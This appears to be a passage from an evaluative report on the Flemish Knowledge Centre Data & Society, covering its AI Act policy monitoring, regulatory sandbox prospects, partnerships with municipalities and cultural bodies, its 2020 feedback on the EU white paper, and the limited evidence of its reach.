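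The same division of powers affects the sandbox that each member state must set up, where companies can try out an AI system with guidance from regulators. The Flemish economy department studied the idea in 2023, before the AI Act was final. *AI Regulatory Sandbox in Vlaanderen* (Verschaeren, Scheere and Voorthuijzen, 2023), the resulting paper, concluded that Flanders could not set one up alone, because the Act requires the supervisory authorities to take part and these are federal. It proposed that a national body provide basic services and refer companies that need more to Flemish innovation projects with testing facilities.

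Verschaeren and colleagues warned that exempting companies from some rules while they test in a sandbox, as companies may expect, would be very difficult and perhaps impossible. They found that industry attached great value to a dialogue in which experience from the tests could lead to changes in the rules. The centre's policy prototyping exercise on supplier contracts offers a small version of this dialogue, but it is not a substitute for a sandbox because it covers the content of contracts rather than the testing of AI systems under a regulator's guidance.

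## Who uses the centre's policy information

The centre is clear about whom it wants to reach, but there is less evidence of who uses its work. In its 2026 advertisement for a student job, the Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij names business and policymakers as its target groups. It says it also supports civil society and citizens with tools, reports and events. In 2020 it listed companies, policymakers, regulators and citizens. *Knowledge Centre for Data and Society* (2025), the centre's entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, repeats the 2020 list almost word for word. A national contact point supplied that entry, so it is not independent evidence of who reads the centre's work.

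These groups need policy monitoring to different degrees. Companies and city councils that use AI have legal duties, while citizens mostly encounter the centre through amai!, the science communication programme. The student's tasks include representing the centre and amai! at a technology festival and at a public science day in autumn 2026, helping with citizen panels and writing up what participants say. Visitors to a festival stand are part of the centre's public but are unlikely to read an explainer on Annex III.

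### The need among companies

Flemish companies report a need for legal information about AI. In the 2025 AI Barometer, a survey of how companies use AI, the Vlaamse overheid reports that about four in ten companies saw unclear legal obligations as an obstacle, whether or not they already used AI. Among companies that lacked AI skills, had trouble hiring people with those skills or found it hard to judge what AI could do for them, 59.7% of AI users and 73.9% of non-users reported a large gap in their knowledge of the legal and ethical framework.

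In *AI Barometer*, the first edition of the survey, Andries, Evens and colleagues found such a gap among 50.9% of AI users in 2021. The AI Act was not yet law then, so there is now more to know, and many of today's users have only recently started with AI. The rise therefore doesn't mean that companies know less than before.

Between 2021 and 2025, the share of AI users who saw a lack of knowledge partners and guidance as an obstacle fell from 39.2% to 37.9%, while the share among non-users rose from 46% to 47.2%. A clearer fall would be expected if support from the Flemish AI plan, which includes the centre, had reached most companies. The comparison is rough, however, because the later survey also covers finance and health care. Neither result is about the centre in particular.

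### Cities and municipalities

The best-documented users are local authorities. *Artificiële intelligentie in het lokaal bestuur*, an information page by VVSG, the association of Flemish cities and municipalities, describes a publication on AI for local authorities that VVSG and the centre wrote together. The publication discusses projects in Flemish municipalities and gives advice on setting up responsible projects. VVSG and the centre also run a series of meetings, with support from VLAIO, where municipal staff share experience of using technology and AI responsibly. One meeting in 2024 dealt with generative AI and chatbots. The page also links to a recording of a webinar that the centre and the AI centre of expertise at Digitaal Vlaanderen gave on the AI Act.

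VVSG's involvement is stronger evidence than a link alone, because it has put its own staff time into the work and the meetings bring the centre into direct contact with municipal employees. It does not show how many people attended or whether any municipality changed a project afterwards. The city of Kortrijk, for instance, has a virtual assistant on its website that answers residents' questions, so the AI Act's transparency rules for chatbots are relevant to it. VVSG lists the assistant as an example of AI in practice but does not say whether the city used the centre's material to check it.

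The VVSG page also shows a risk of working through umbrella organisations, which is that the centre can no longer keep its material up to date once they have rewritten it. The page dates the AI Act's first bans to February 2024, a year too early, describes the literacy duty in its old form and refers to the changes in the Digital Omnibus as still to come. The centre has published newer explainers on these points, but a municipal official who relied on the VVSG page would have outdated information. UNIZO avoids part of this problem by hosting a copy of the centre's deadline timeline, although a copy can also become outdated.

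### A referral from the Netherlands and a library entry

DEN, a Dutch institute for the cultural sector, published *What does the European AI Act mean for cultural organizations?* on 3 February 2025, the day after the Act's first bans took effect. The article advises cultural organisations to list their AI systems, inform visitors, train staff and agree on how to handle AI. For the last step, DEN refers readers to the centre's tools and to a discussion tool that it was still developing.

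The referral shows that an organisation outside Flanders knew the centre's tools and thought them worth recommending. The shared language probably helped. But DEN recommends the tools for discussing ethical positions and drawing up internal guidelines, and wrote its own summary of the law. That summary gives 1 February 2025 as the date the Act took effect, six months after it entered into force. The referral is therefore stronger evidence of interest in the centre's practical tools than in its policy monitoring. DEN has since added its own step-by-step plan for drafting an AI policy, so its readers may now need the centre's tools less.

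The library catalogue Kenniswest lists the *Belgian and Flemish Policy Makers' Guide to AI Regulation*, which the Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij published in 2022. The entry, dated 30 March 2023, links to the guide on the centre's website and makes it easier to find for people who do not follow the centre. The entry gives no information about loans or readers, and there is no public evidence that the policymakers named in the title have read the guide.

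### What experts told the centre about the 2020 white paper

Some of the people the centre wants to reach also contribute to its work. On 4 June 2020, the Knowledge Centre Data & Society consulted a panel of experts from Flanders on the European Commission's white paper on AI, issued that February. The published summary does not name the panel members, but it refers to "certain representatives" who found the white paper's definition of AI too broad, which suggests that some of the experts spoke for organisations.

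The centre grouped the feedback under eight points. It welcomed a definition of AI that went beyond machine learning, the focus of the Commission's own expert group. But it advised the Commission to base the definition on the scale, actions and consequences of AI, because such a definition would last longer. Its guide for policymakers, published two years later, was more dismissive of disputes over definitions.

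The centre also commented on the balance between promoting AI and regulating it. The white paper called its plans for investment and innovation an "ecosystem of excellence" and its plans for rules an "ecosystem of trust". The centre found more and clearer actions in the plans for excellence, and asked for an equally concrete roadmap for ethics, social welfare and the law. It wanted the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals to guide innovation from the start, rather than be added as a requirement later. It also asked for clearer definitions of terms such as "human dignity".

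In one of the eight points, the centre argued that the Commission's approach implied an "untenable hierarchy of rights", in which privacy and data protection would get more EU-wide protection against AI than other rights, such as equality. It proposed requirements for every use of AI with a relevant impact on equality or fundamental rights.

The centre objected that the white paper's discussion of skills concentrated on students. It asked for retraining for employees, enough expertise among the officials who would have to check AI systems, and information for the public about their rights. It also asked why the Commission had left out military AI, and whether the paper needed revising after the outbreak of COVID-19, for example to cover contact-tracing apps.

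The centre published the full feedback as a report and a summary on AI4EU, a European platform for AI. AIhub, a website about AI research, republished the summary on 7 September 2020. The summary ends with an invitation from AI4EU's observatory for organisations that had taken part in the Commission's open consultation to share their contributions. This suggests, but does not prove, that the centre had also sent its feedback to the Commission.

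The final AI Act partly matches the panel's views. It includes a duty on AI literacy that covers employees, but it excludes systems used only for military purposes and applies its strictest requirements to listed uses and regulated products, not to every use that affects fundamental rights. The match on literacy is weak evidence of the panel's influence, because many other organisations also responded to the white paper and the law changed repeatedly before its adoption.

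### AI governance in the Flemish administration

The centre's work with UNESCO and Digitaal Vlaanderen brought it closer to policymakers. This work was part of a wider project, listed in the OECD's database as *AI-Ready Flemish Public Administration* (2025). The project aims to help Flemish public bodies adapt how they govern AI and introduce digital laws quickly, especially the AI Act. It uses UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, which is used to assess how prepared a government is for AI.

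The centre's part addressed the narrower question of how the Flemish administration sees responsible use of AI within its own organisation. In its October 2026 blog post, the Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij defines AI governance as agreements that ensure AI systems work as they should. It argues that public services must meet a higher standard because their decisions have a large impact, they have to set an example and strict rules apply to them. The description of the interviews and three workshops behind the shared vision does not give the number of participants or their departments, so it is hard to judge how widely the administration shares that vision.

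The partners found that the administration already has principles for AI, which call for democratic, trustworthy and human-centred AI, competent staff, careful use of data and attention to people and the planet. Trustworthiness depends on eight conditions, including transparency, human oversight, non-discrimination and privacy. The centre argues that to put the principles into practice, employees have to know which rules to follow, and the administration has to check whether they follow them and correct what goes wrong. For example, the principle of human oversight could become a rule on which official must check an AI-written letter before it goes to a citizen.

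This is the first of six points in the vision. The other five are that the administration should build locally on a shared foundation, give governance the appropriate weight at the right moment, treat governance as permanent work, accept the responsibility that comes with AI and keep "humanity in the loop". The last is a play on "human in the loop", the usual term for a person who can check or stop an automated process. The second and third points would suit a government where a small agency with one chatbot needs less procedure than a department that uses AI to decide on benefits.

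This case offers the clearest route from the centre's work to policy, because the agency responsible for digital government helped write the shared vision. But the vision does not bind any department, and the blog appeared six weeks before early December 2026, too recently to expect new procedures.

### Evidence of reach and influence

The available sources give no figures on how many people use the centre's policy information, such as the number of newsletter subscribers, downloads or website visits. No annual report with such figures was found.

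The Flemish government's evaluation of its first AI plan comes closest to an independent judgement. Van der Graaf and colleagues reported in September 2023 that their interviewees were positive about the centre, the Flemish AI Academy and amai!. They concluded that all three had made progress, but that it was unclear how far they had improved professionals' knowledge of AI or public awareness of it. The evaluation concentrated on the research part of the plan, so measuring these effects was outside its scope. The interviews show that the centre had a good reputation among people involved in Flemish AI policy, but they are much weaker evidence about companies that had never heard of it.

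The evaluators also found that the plan as a whole lacked concrete objectives with indicators and target values. They recommended setting these for each part of the plan, along with one or two indicators for its overall impact. One example was the number of companies or organisations that the plan's partners refer to one another. For the policy monitoring, the centre could similarly count the federations that pass on an explainer, which would be an inexpensive way to test whether working through umbrella organisations succeeds.

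There is some evidence that this route suits Flemish companies. In the 2021 survey, Andries and colleagues found that only 9.7% of companies knew of the Flemish AI plan, while 3.2% had attended information sessions or used other AI services from federations and employers' organisations, and another 18.1% knew of these services. The survey represented about 34,500 companies with at least five employees, so 3.2% is roughly 1,100 companies. The researchers warn against using the percentages to judge or compare initiatives, since each has its own audience and many had only just started. They discuss no separate result for the centre. imec-MICT in Ghent, one of the research groups behind the survey, is also a partner in the centre.

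Official documents mention the centre mostly as something the government funds. Departement EWI's plan for the evaluation, *Plan van aanpak voor de in 2023 geplande evaluaties* (2022), refers to the minister's policy note for 2019–2024, which announced that the government would develop the centre to clarify the ethical aspects of AI. This shows early political support. A parliamentary document or official opinion that relied on one of the centre's explainers would be better evidence of influence, but no such citation has been found.
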